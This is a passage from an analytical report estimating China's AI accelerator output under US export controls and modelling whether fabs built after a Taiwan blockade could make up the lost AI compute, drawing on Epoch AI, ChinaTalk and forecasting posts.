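| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Analysts compare accelerators by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same arithmetic speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million. Huawei therefore makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The smuggling figures are the least certain part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two memory distributors.

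In 2025, JP Morgan forecast that Huawei would get 800,000 to 850,000 large processor dies from Chinese fabs in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. That would be enough for about 720,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than the 1.07 million in Epoch AI's estimate.

Fab capacity itself looks sufficient. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 at 7 nanometers and below, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and calls the estimate conservative. A wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's dies, and each chip needs two. Even if only 30 percent of the dies worked and a fifth of the finished chips failed, 1.07 million chips would take about 60,000 wafers, or one month of SMIC's capacity. But phone chips also use this capacity. SMIC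 also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes three for similar chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Memory is the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's main memory maker, to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI used these forecasts to estimate accelerator output, assuming that Huawei gets 65 to 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and that finished chips appear five months after CXMT starts the wafers. It found that Chinese HBM would support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output that year. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

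Chinese companies delayed a shortage by stockpiling about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC despite the controls, The Decoder reports. Much of China's apparent success in replacing foreign chips in 2024 and 2025 therefore depended on foreign parts.

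The Ascend 950PR, probably the first Ascend chip to combine Chinese processors with Chinese memory, reached mass production in early 2026, a little over three years after the first controls. That lag is shorter than for most of the American fabs, but the chip has only about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

### What China could have bought

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the AI chips that Chinese companies own or can rent.

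| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The import figures rest mainly on company accounts. ChinaTalk estimated smuggling and renting with simulations that drew thousands of times from a range of plausible values, and it raised its estimate for 2025 by 30 percent after news of a single smuggling case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median for smuggling, 660,000. In a separate estimate, ChinaTalk worked backward from what Chinese AI models need and also got about 2.8 million. Less than a third of the total came from Chinese designers, and some of their chips contained foreign parts.

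China's earlier purchases give only a rough idea of what it would have bought under free trade. Nvidia supplied 90 percent of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted markets had brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. A quarter of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

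That is probably too high, because American spending on AI has since grown so fast. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. If China's share of Nvidia's output had fallen to 10 percent, China would still have bought 2.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The orders for 2 million H200s suggest a similar figure, since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. However, buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need.

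Chinese designers will together make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with Huawei accounting for about 80 percent. Under free trade, China could have bought two to five times as much computing power from Nvidia alone. Smuggling and renting chips narrow the gap, but prices suggest that they haven't closed it. EconoTimes reported that the quoted price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to late October 2026.

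Worldwide, though, the controls did little to reduce the supply of AI chips, because Nvidia could sell elsewhere the chips that China didn't get. Accelerators made entirely in China could add to that supply. By Epoch AI's conversion rates, the Ascends with Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. At the recent pace of growth, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide increases by that much in about nine days. Some of the addition isn't due to the controls, because Huawei was making Ascends before 2022.

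### Did the controls speed up China's program?

After eight years of subsidies, Chinese AI companies still preferred to buy Nvidia's accelerators, which were faster and easier to program than Chinese ones. Once the controls made Nvidia's chips scarce, the companies had to try alternatives. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, eventually said that the company's market share in China had fallen to zero. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. This is the best evidence that a cut-off can bring domestic chipmakers customers when subsidies alone have not.

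Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese AI companies run more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips and find faults in the software, which Huawei then fixes. The loop is still weak. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

Beijing's reluctance to allow imports suggests that its political will has also lasted. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) reports that analysts saw the limited H200 purchases as a way to ease a temporary shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the aim. But the government wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. The third fund's size is weak evidence of a change, because the second fund was already almost 50 percent larger than the first.

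The controls also made Chinese chips harder to produce. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC probably can't get beyond processes of about 5 nanometers this decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is falling further behind because of such restrictions. It projects that the best American chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the time of writing to seventeen times by 2027. If the controls had covered only finished chips, Huawei would have had the same captive customers and much better factories.

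*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings argument that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese AI progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are the usual examples, but *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained them on American chips, Nvidia's H800s. More efficient software also doesn't increase the number of chips available.

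Statistical studies give little support to the idea of a stimulus. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses a difference-in-differences method to compare patent applications in fields affected by American technology restrictions with those in other fields. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to the unaffected fields. Chinese inventors' applications in China showed no significant decline, but their applications abroad fell, possibly because companies that had aimed at the American market had less reason to innovate. These companies may also have stopped seeking patents in countries where they no longer expected to sell. The restrictions in the study cover far more than AI chips, and patents are a poor measure of how many accelerators a country can make.

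The data on investment are less formal. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of machines that bond chips directly on top of each other. The controls don't cover most of these machines. According to Epoch AI, China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to stack processors this way to make up for SMIC's older manufacturing processes, but the first Ascend chip to use the technique isn't due until 2030. The controls seem to have steered investment toward technology that China can still buy, but that doesn't mean they have raised total investment.

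Both accounts of the program can be true. The subsidies paid for factories that could make a usable accelerator, and the controls gave those factories buyers. But the controls also kept the factories technologically behind and cut off more chips than China has so far been able to replace.

### Lessons for a blockade of Taiwan

American buyers who lost access to TSMC would probably respond much as Chinese buyers did. They would try Intel's and Samsung's fabs, which they now mostly avoid, and accept worse chips and more engineering work. China's experience with HBM also supports the case for funding memory and packaging along with processors.

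The United States would start from a much stronger position than China did. It could still buy ASML's machines and, unless the conflict spread, Korean memory. TSMC's Arizona fab already makes better processors than SMIC can. American fabs could therefore replace lost chips faster than Chinese ones have.

But China has still been able to get chips from the rest of the world. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's total, and both depend on TSMC continuing to make them. During a blockade, few new accelerators would be available anywhere to smuggle or rent. The loss of supply would also be worldwide, so the new fabs would have to replace the lost chips before they could increase the world's supply.

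Chinese chipmakers can also invest on the assumption that the controls will last for years and that their government will protect them if the controls end sooner. A blockade of Taiwan might end within months, and American buyers would then want to return to TSMC. The US government would have less reason to stop them than China would have to stop its own buyers from returning to foreign suppliers, because Taiwan is friendly to the US.

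The controls may also have made a blockade more likely. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that China has less to lose from a disruption to the supply of Taiwan's best chips now that it can't freely buy them. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, which would give Beijing a reason to act before the new American fabs are ready. A disruption would still hurt China badly, however. Epoch AI traced chips through both countries' industries and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

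## Scenario calculations and forecasts: a blockade of Taiwan

A blockade of Taiwan would cut the supply of AI accelerators within months, while fabs built in response would start adding to it years later. Simple arithmetic can show when, if ever, those fabs would make up the loss. The answer depends more on what happens to chip production once shipping resumes than on how many fabs governments pay for.

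### The break-even date

Suppose the computing power of the accelerators made each year grows at a constant rate g, so that after t years output is e^(gt) times its starting level. A shock removes a share s of that output for D years, then production immediately returns to its old trend. After a response lag of L years, new fabs raise output by a share u above that trend and keep it there.

The compute lost during the shock is:

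(s/g)(e^(gD) − 1)

The compute gained between the opening of the new fabs and a later year T is:

(u/g)(e^(gT) − e^(gL))

At the break-even date the two are equal, which gives:

e^(gT) = e^(gL) + (s/u)(e^(gD) − 1)

For example, suppose output doubles every year, a shock cuts output by 80 percent for one year, and new fabs raise output by 10 percent starting five years after the shock began. Then e^(gL) is 32 and the last term is 8, so e^(gT) is 40 and T is about 5.3 years. The new fabs make up for all the lost output in less than four months.

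They can do this because the loss is fixed and the industry has grown so much by the time they open. Output in year five is 32 times its starting level, so a 10 percent increase adds more than three times what the world made per year when the blockade began.

### When the blockade sets back growth

Now change one assumption. Instead of returning to its old trend, production resumes from where it stopped and grows at the old rate from there. The shock has then moved the whole growth path back by d years. With the new fabs, output is (1 + u)e^(g(t − d)), and it regains the baseline only if:

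1 + u ≥ e^(gd)

If output doubles every year, making up for a one-year setback takes twice as much capacity. A 10 percent increase makes up for only about seven weeks. After a one-year setback and a 10 percent increase in capacity, output stays at 55 percent of the baseline as long as growth continues, and total compute never catches up with the baseline total.

The same blockade and new fabs can therefore lead to either a full recovery in 5.3 years or a permanent shortfall of 45 percent. Expecting a long-run gain means assuming that production will rebound to its old trend, or to within a few weeks of it.

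A full rebound means that on the day the blockade ends, chipmakers have as much working capacity as they would have had without it. They would have to keep installing equipment on schedule during the blockade, but much of it was planned for Taiwan, which couldn't import it. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold grew about 2.5-fold a year. This suggests that most of the growth came from more production lines rather than better chips. If a one-year blockade stopped the expansion but not the improvement in chip designs, the setback would be about ten months.

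That estimate is probably too pessimistic. ASML would keep making lithography machines during a blockade, and chipmakers could install the backlog afterward or send some of it to other countries. Korean companies could keep expanding memory production. Designers would have a newer generation of chips ready when the fabs restarted. Growth could therefore run faster than usual for a year or two and close part of the gap. But a 10 percent response would not make up for even a two-month setback.

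### Current growth and measured lags

The contrast is larger with Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of 2.5-fold growth a year. The next table uses the same one-year shock, 80 percent loss and 10 percent response, and assumes a full rebound. Its lags come from the American project records and are counted from the 2021 shortage.

| Fab used for the lag | Response lag | Break-even date | Wait after the fab opens |
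|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 4 months |
| Samsung, Taylor (minimum) | 4.5 years | 4.7 years | 10 weeks |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 6.6 years | 6.6 years | 11 days |
| Intel, Ohio | 9.5 years | 9.5 years | Under a day |

The last two rows show the limits of the formula. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for 9.5 years would multiply output about 6,000 times, so a 10 percent response would mean adding 600 times today's production, which no government could plan for.

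Even the top row would be hard to achieve. In the earlier Arizona example, a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month and makes only Blackwell GPUs would produce about 4.8 million of them a year. By the same method, world output at the start of 2027 will be roughly 30 million a year. After 3.9 years of growth, 10 percent of world output would be about 110 million a year, which would take 23 such fabs. If each chip were four times as powerful by then, six fabs would be enough, but TSMC's Arizona campus has only one in production so far.

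A 2 percent response is easier to imagine. With a full rebound and a lag of 3.9 years, it would still break even after five years. If the blockade set back growth, the response would make up for eight days of the setback.

The response also has to keep growing to remain a constant share of output. A group of fabs that added 10 percent when they opened and never improved would add 4 percent a year later and under 2 percent the year after. This decline barely changes the break-even date in a full rebound, because the fabs make up the loss so quickly. But it means a single round of construction would give AI only a temporary boost. A lasting boost would require more fabs and new equipment every year, long after the emergency ended.

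The table below shows how much extra capacity it would take to undo setbacks of different lengths. The right-hand column uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Setback | Output doubles yearly | 2.5-fold growth | 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Three months | 19% | 26% | 35% |
| Six months | 41% | 58% | 82% |
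| One year | 100% | 150% | 230% |

Growth at these rates can't continue for long without many new fabs. The four leading designers used about 12 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2025. If their use grew 2.2-fold a year, their annual use would equal the whole 2025 supply in less than three years. With slower growth of 1.5-fold a year, a one-year setback would require 50 percent more capacity instead of 150 percent. But a full rebound with a 4.5-year lag would break even after 5.7 years instead of 4.7, because the lost chips would remain a larger part of the total.

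### Three months, one year, or no fabs left

The scenarios below use 2.5-fold growth and a lag of 4.5 years. They assume that a blockade removes 90 percent of new AI compute, because TSMC does all its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan and, according to a Stanford University report described by the Taipei Times (2026), makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips. The response sizes are guesses, and the guess for the longer blockade is generous.

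| Scenario | Shortfall in total AI compute when the blockade ends | Break-even date with a full rebound | Extra output needed if growth stops for the whole blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month blockade, 2% response | 18% | 4.7 years | 26% |
| One-year blockade, 10% response | 54% | 4.7 years | 150% |
| Fabs destroyed | Not applicable | No rebound possible | 900% |

The actual loss from a three-month blockade could be much smaller than 18 percent. If Taiwan's power plants had enough fuel, TSMC could keep making chips and ship them after the blockade ended. *Taiwan Chip Risk*, World Trade Scanner's reprint of Mickle's New York Times investigation, reports that many of the largest American technology companies hold enough chips to operate for several months. Those stocks would keep existing businesses running but would do little for companies trying to double their computing power.

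A long-run gain is most plausible after a three-month blockade, since production might end up only a few weeks behind its old trend. But governments would also have the least reason to act in this scenario. The CHIPS Act took more than a year to pass even with a finished plan, and the blockade would be over before Congress had agreed on a bill. Buyers might go back to Taiwan as quickly as they went back to Chinese rare earths.

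After a short blockade, lenders or customers could also push TSMC to build some of its planned Taiwanese fabs in Arizona or Japan instead. This would not increase the total number of fabs worldwide, and delays from moving the projects could reduce it for a few years.

At the end of a one-year blockade, the world would have less than half the AI compute it would otherwise have had. With a full rebound, the shortfall would shrink to about 22 percent a year later and 2 percent by the time the new fabs opened. By then, AI developers would have gone several years without the lost chips.

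Governments would have the motive and the time to respond to a one-year blockade, and buyers might sign the long contracts they have so far avoided. But Taiwan's chipmakers would also miss a year of expansion, some machines would need requalifying after the long shutdown, and some engineers would leave. If this set growth back by only three months, governments would have to raise world output by 26 percent to reach the baseline.

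If the fabs were destroyed, chips would still be missing after shipping resumed. If surviving producers made a tenth of the old output and grew at the old rate, the world would remain about two and a half years behind the baseline permanently. Catching up would require faster growth. At fourfold growth a year, yearly output would reach the baseline after nearly five years, and total compute would take longer. At threefold growth, yearly output would take more than twelve years.

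AI compute grew about sixfold in 2023, so fourfold growth has a precedent, but the 2023 growth relied on existing fabs. After a war, chipmakers would have to replace the machines too. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, cite an estimate that TSMC owned half of all ASML's machines.

The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take three years and $350 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2021). That sum no longer looks extraordinary, since TSMC alone plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. But three years looks too short, because TSMC's first Arizona fab took four and a half years from announcement to production, even with Taiwan's engineers and suppliers available to help.

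### Recession and lost investment

The formula assumes that companies keep buying as many chips as the industry can make. A blockade would probably cause a deep recession, which could slow growth in AI compute even after chip supply recovered. The confidential industry report that Mickle described projected about twice as much damage to the United States as the 2008 recession caused. According to World Trade Scanner, it also projected a 16 percent fall in China's output.

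Small changes in growth have large effects. If a recession cut the growth of AI compute from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year for two years, output would end up 36 percent below the baseline and would have to increase by 56 percent to make up the difference. Slowing growth from 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold a year for two years would cancel most of the benefit of a 10 percent response.

ITIF (2025) estimated that a major disruption to the chip trade with Taiwan would raise the price American producers pay for logic chips by 59 percent. At that price, a fixed budget would buy 37 percent fewer chips. High prices would also encourage chipmakers to build fabs, but ITIF points out that a company can't get a $30 billion fab running as soon as prices rise.

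AI companies might be hit less hard than the average business. The largest ones finance data centers partly from their own profits, and during a blockade the owners of existing accelerators could charge much more for their use. Companies that couldn't buy chips might save the money and spend it when supply returned. They might also keep building power plants and data centers, so that new chips could be used as soon as they arrived. But Nvidia would have very little to sell, and investors might want a higher return to finance another expansion after the industry had lost its only major supplier.

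### Missing engineers

New fabs also need people who can run them. In *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 ChinaTalk interview, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that if Taiwan's industry suddenly stopped, other countries would need at least a few years to build fabs and would have no assurance of good yields. Without Taiwan's engineers, they would be "a decade behind, at least".

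The other guest, Hassan Khan, said that many employees of TSMC's suppliers aren't Taiwanese and would be willing to leave, taking what they know to fabs elsewhere. Khan expected other countries to gain from this but the world as a whole to lose, with a delay before the new fabs worked well.

A blockade that left people free to communicate would do less harm than an invasion. TSMC's engineers could advise Arizona by video, though Khan reported that TSMC considers this less effective than having its best people there in person. Yadav and Reason thought Taiwan was unlikely to evacuate key staff during an invasion, partly because somebody would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance. They found it more credible that Taiwan would sabotage its chipmaking equipment. Sabotage without evacuation would be about the worst outcome for rebuilding abroad, because the machines would be lost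 and the experts trapped on the island.

In the formula, a lack of engineers lengthens L and lowers u. If new fabs opened on time but half their chips failed instead of the expected quarter, a 10 percent response would fall to under 7 percent.

### Redundancy already under construction

TSMC is already moving some advanced production abroad. Besides its Arizona fabs, it has a new plant in Japan that will make chips more advanced than first planned, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025). Every such plant reduces both the chip supply a blockade could cut off and the capacity a government would still need to build afterward.

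Better preparation would reduce both the losses from a blockade and the gains from the response to it. The break-even date depends on s divided by u, so if overseas plants halved both the damage and the response, the date would stay the same, but the long-run gain would be half as large.

Building at existing sites could shorten the lag, however. Adding fabs to TSMC's Arizona campus might take only a little over three years, like the third fab there.

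The date of the blockade therefore matters, and Arizona's wafers will be more useful in an emergency once nearby plants can package them. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* predicts that new capacity abroad will soften a disruption but describes replacing Taiwan's chips as nearly impossible, even over several years. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States will probably rely on Taiwan for decades, even if it reshores some production.

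### What forecasters have said

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the start of 2026, argues that AI forecasts should account for a possible war. It cites a prediction market that gave an invasion about a 22 percent chance by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030, though the post's author thought the 2027 figure a bit high. Some well-known forecasters had moved their median date for superhuman AI into the 2030s. A war might therefore come first, for reasons unrelated to AI, and it "would almost certainly slow down progress in AI".

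The post cites two estimates of how long the slowdown would last, which differ by a factor of nine. The shorter, 20 months, comes from another report. The post describes it as the time other firms would need to catch up with TSMC, but gives no calculation. Even if 20 months were right, the shortage of accelerators could last much longer, because matching TSMC's technology is a different task from replacing its volume. At the current rate of growth, undoing a 20-month setback would require 4.6 times as much capacity.

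The longer estimate comes from the introduction to the ChinaTalk interview, which predicts that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s "for perhaps 15 years". The introduction has no model behind this number, and neither guest repeats it. Breckenfeld's "decade" was a remark in conversation about a worst case in which Taiwan's engineers were unavailable. Both estimates predate TSMC's first working fab in Arizona. They are better evidence that experts expected a very slow recovery than of how long recovery would take.

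*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gives a more explicit calculation. It builds on AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. In the post's simulation, OpenBrain's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year until an invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. The flow then grows at its old rate from that lower level. In some versions, the government also gives OpenBrain its rivals' computers, which multiplies its compute by 2.5.

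This is an extreme form of the setback assumption. At the simulation's growth rate, a 12-fold to 18-fold cut puts new supply permanently 2.0 to 2.4 years behind. The simulation doesn't include any fabs built in response, so it couldn't have shown a long-run gain. It was designed to test whether the United States would keep its lead, and its results indicate that an invasion could let DeepCent catch up within a few years.

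*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* predicted that an invasion would drastically reduce the supply of AI chips for many years. Production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs, but those would have no spare capacity, and adapting chip designs to them would take time. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that this overstated TSMC's importance, because Samsung was only about one generation behind and Nvidia had recently used it to make advanced GPUs.

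The paper's writers replied that they had never thought transformative AI impossible without TSMC. They expected a delay of a few years while Nvidia bid for Samsung's capacity, Samsung got out of other contracts, engineers reworked the designs, and somebody built fabs for all of TSMC's former customers. In 2023 they doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple, but that doubt now looks weaker because AI companies have far more money to spend on chips. They also warned that in a boom AI companies would already be using the alternative fabs, leaving nowhere to move production. That argument has become stronger, since leading-edge capacity was scarce everywhere by 2026.

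The two sides argued about how long the delay would last. Neither considered whether the fabs built for customers cut off from TSMC might leave a surplus once Taiwan's fabs reopened. That is the most direct way a blockade could increase capacity, and it would require enough machines, engineers and buyers for both groups of fabs.

Strategy exercises can show what players might do under pressure, but they don't estimate how fast anyone could rebuild either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which participants play governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized TSMC's factories, mainly because of competition for compute. American and other Western companies then fell far behind, because they could buy chips only from plants outside Taiwan.

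The prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* comes closest to a forecast of the net effect. Its traders gave an 18 percent chance that a war would bring advanced AI sooner. The market uses play money and apparently has only about 15 traders, so the estimate reflects few opinions. Its creator wanted to compare the damage to the chip supply with the boost from military research. Traders could also have bet on new fabs speeding up AI in the 2030s, but neither the question nor the comments mention that possibility. One commenter noted that nobody could know when AI would have arrived without the war.

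Najafi's suggestion that other countries could emerge stronger is the closest thing to a published forecast of a delayed gain. Forecasters may have ignored this effect because they think it is small, or because they expect the most important events in AI to happen before any new fab could open.

### Would the capacity arrive in time?

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 13 times during a response lag of 3.9 years, to more than a century of full-time work. The trend may well not last that long, but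 unless it slowed a great deal, AI capabilities would still change substantially in four years.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a blockade began in January 2027 and the response took as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab, the new capacity would arrive around the end of 2030. At that pace, a government would have had to start in the spring of 2024 to have fabs ready by March 2028.

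A blockade would also delay OpenAI's automated researcher, which would give the new fabs more time to open first. The 2025 LessWrong model cites an estimate that about half of past AI progress came from more compute and half from better algorithms. If a one-year blockade stopped only the progress that comes from compute, it would delay the automated researcher by about six months, to the autumn of 2028. The delay would probably be longer, since researchers also need compute to test algorithms. The new fabs would open first only if the delay were more than two and a half years. Destroyed fabs might cause a delay that long, but a three-month blockade almost certainly wouldn't.

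Hardware would still matter after such systems existed, because automated researchers run on chips. A company with 10 percent more chips could run about 10 percent more researchers, or let each one work faster. The LessWrong model also assumes that the amount of work AI researchers do is proportional to the compute they use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once AI agents do valuable work, a country's economic power may depend on how many AI chips it has. Fabs that opened in 2031 could therefore be more valuable than the same fabs today.

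This is a good reason not to dismiss late capacity, but extra chips in 2031 could increase how much work AI does in the 2030s without bringing forward the date when AI can do research by itself. Automated engineers might also help chipmakers build fabs faster and improve yields. That would shorten the response lag, but it would also raise the baseline, because they would be just as useful without a blockade.

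In the break-even calculation, a chip made in 2031 also counts the same as one made in 2027. Suppose instead that each doubling of total compute matters equally, so the effect depends on the percentage by which the world is ahead of or behind the baseline. In the one-year blockade with a full rebound, total compute falls as much as 54 percent below the baseline and later rises 10 percent above it. That 10 percent lead is small compared with having had half as much compute when automated research was beginning. By this measure, the new fabs would need roughly 12 years, rather than 11 weeks, to make up for the shortage.
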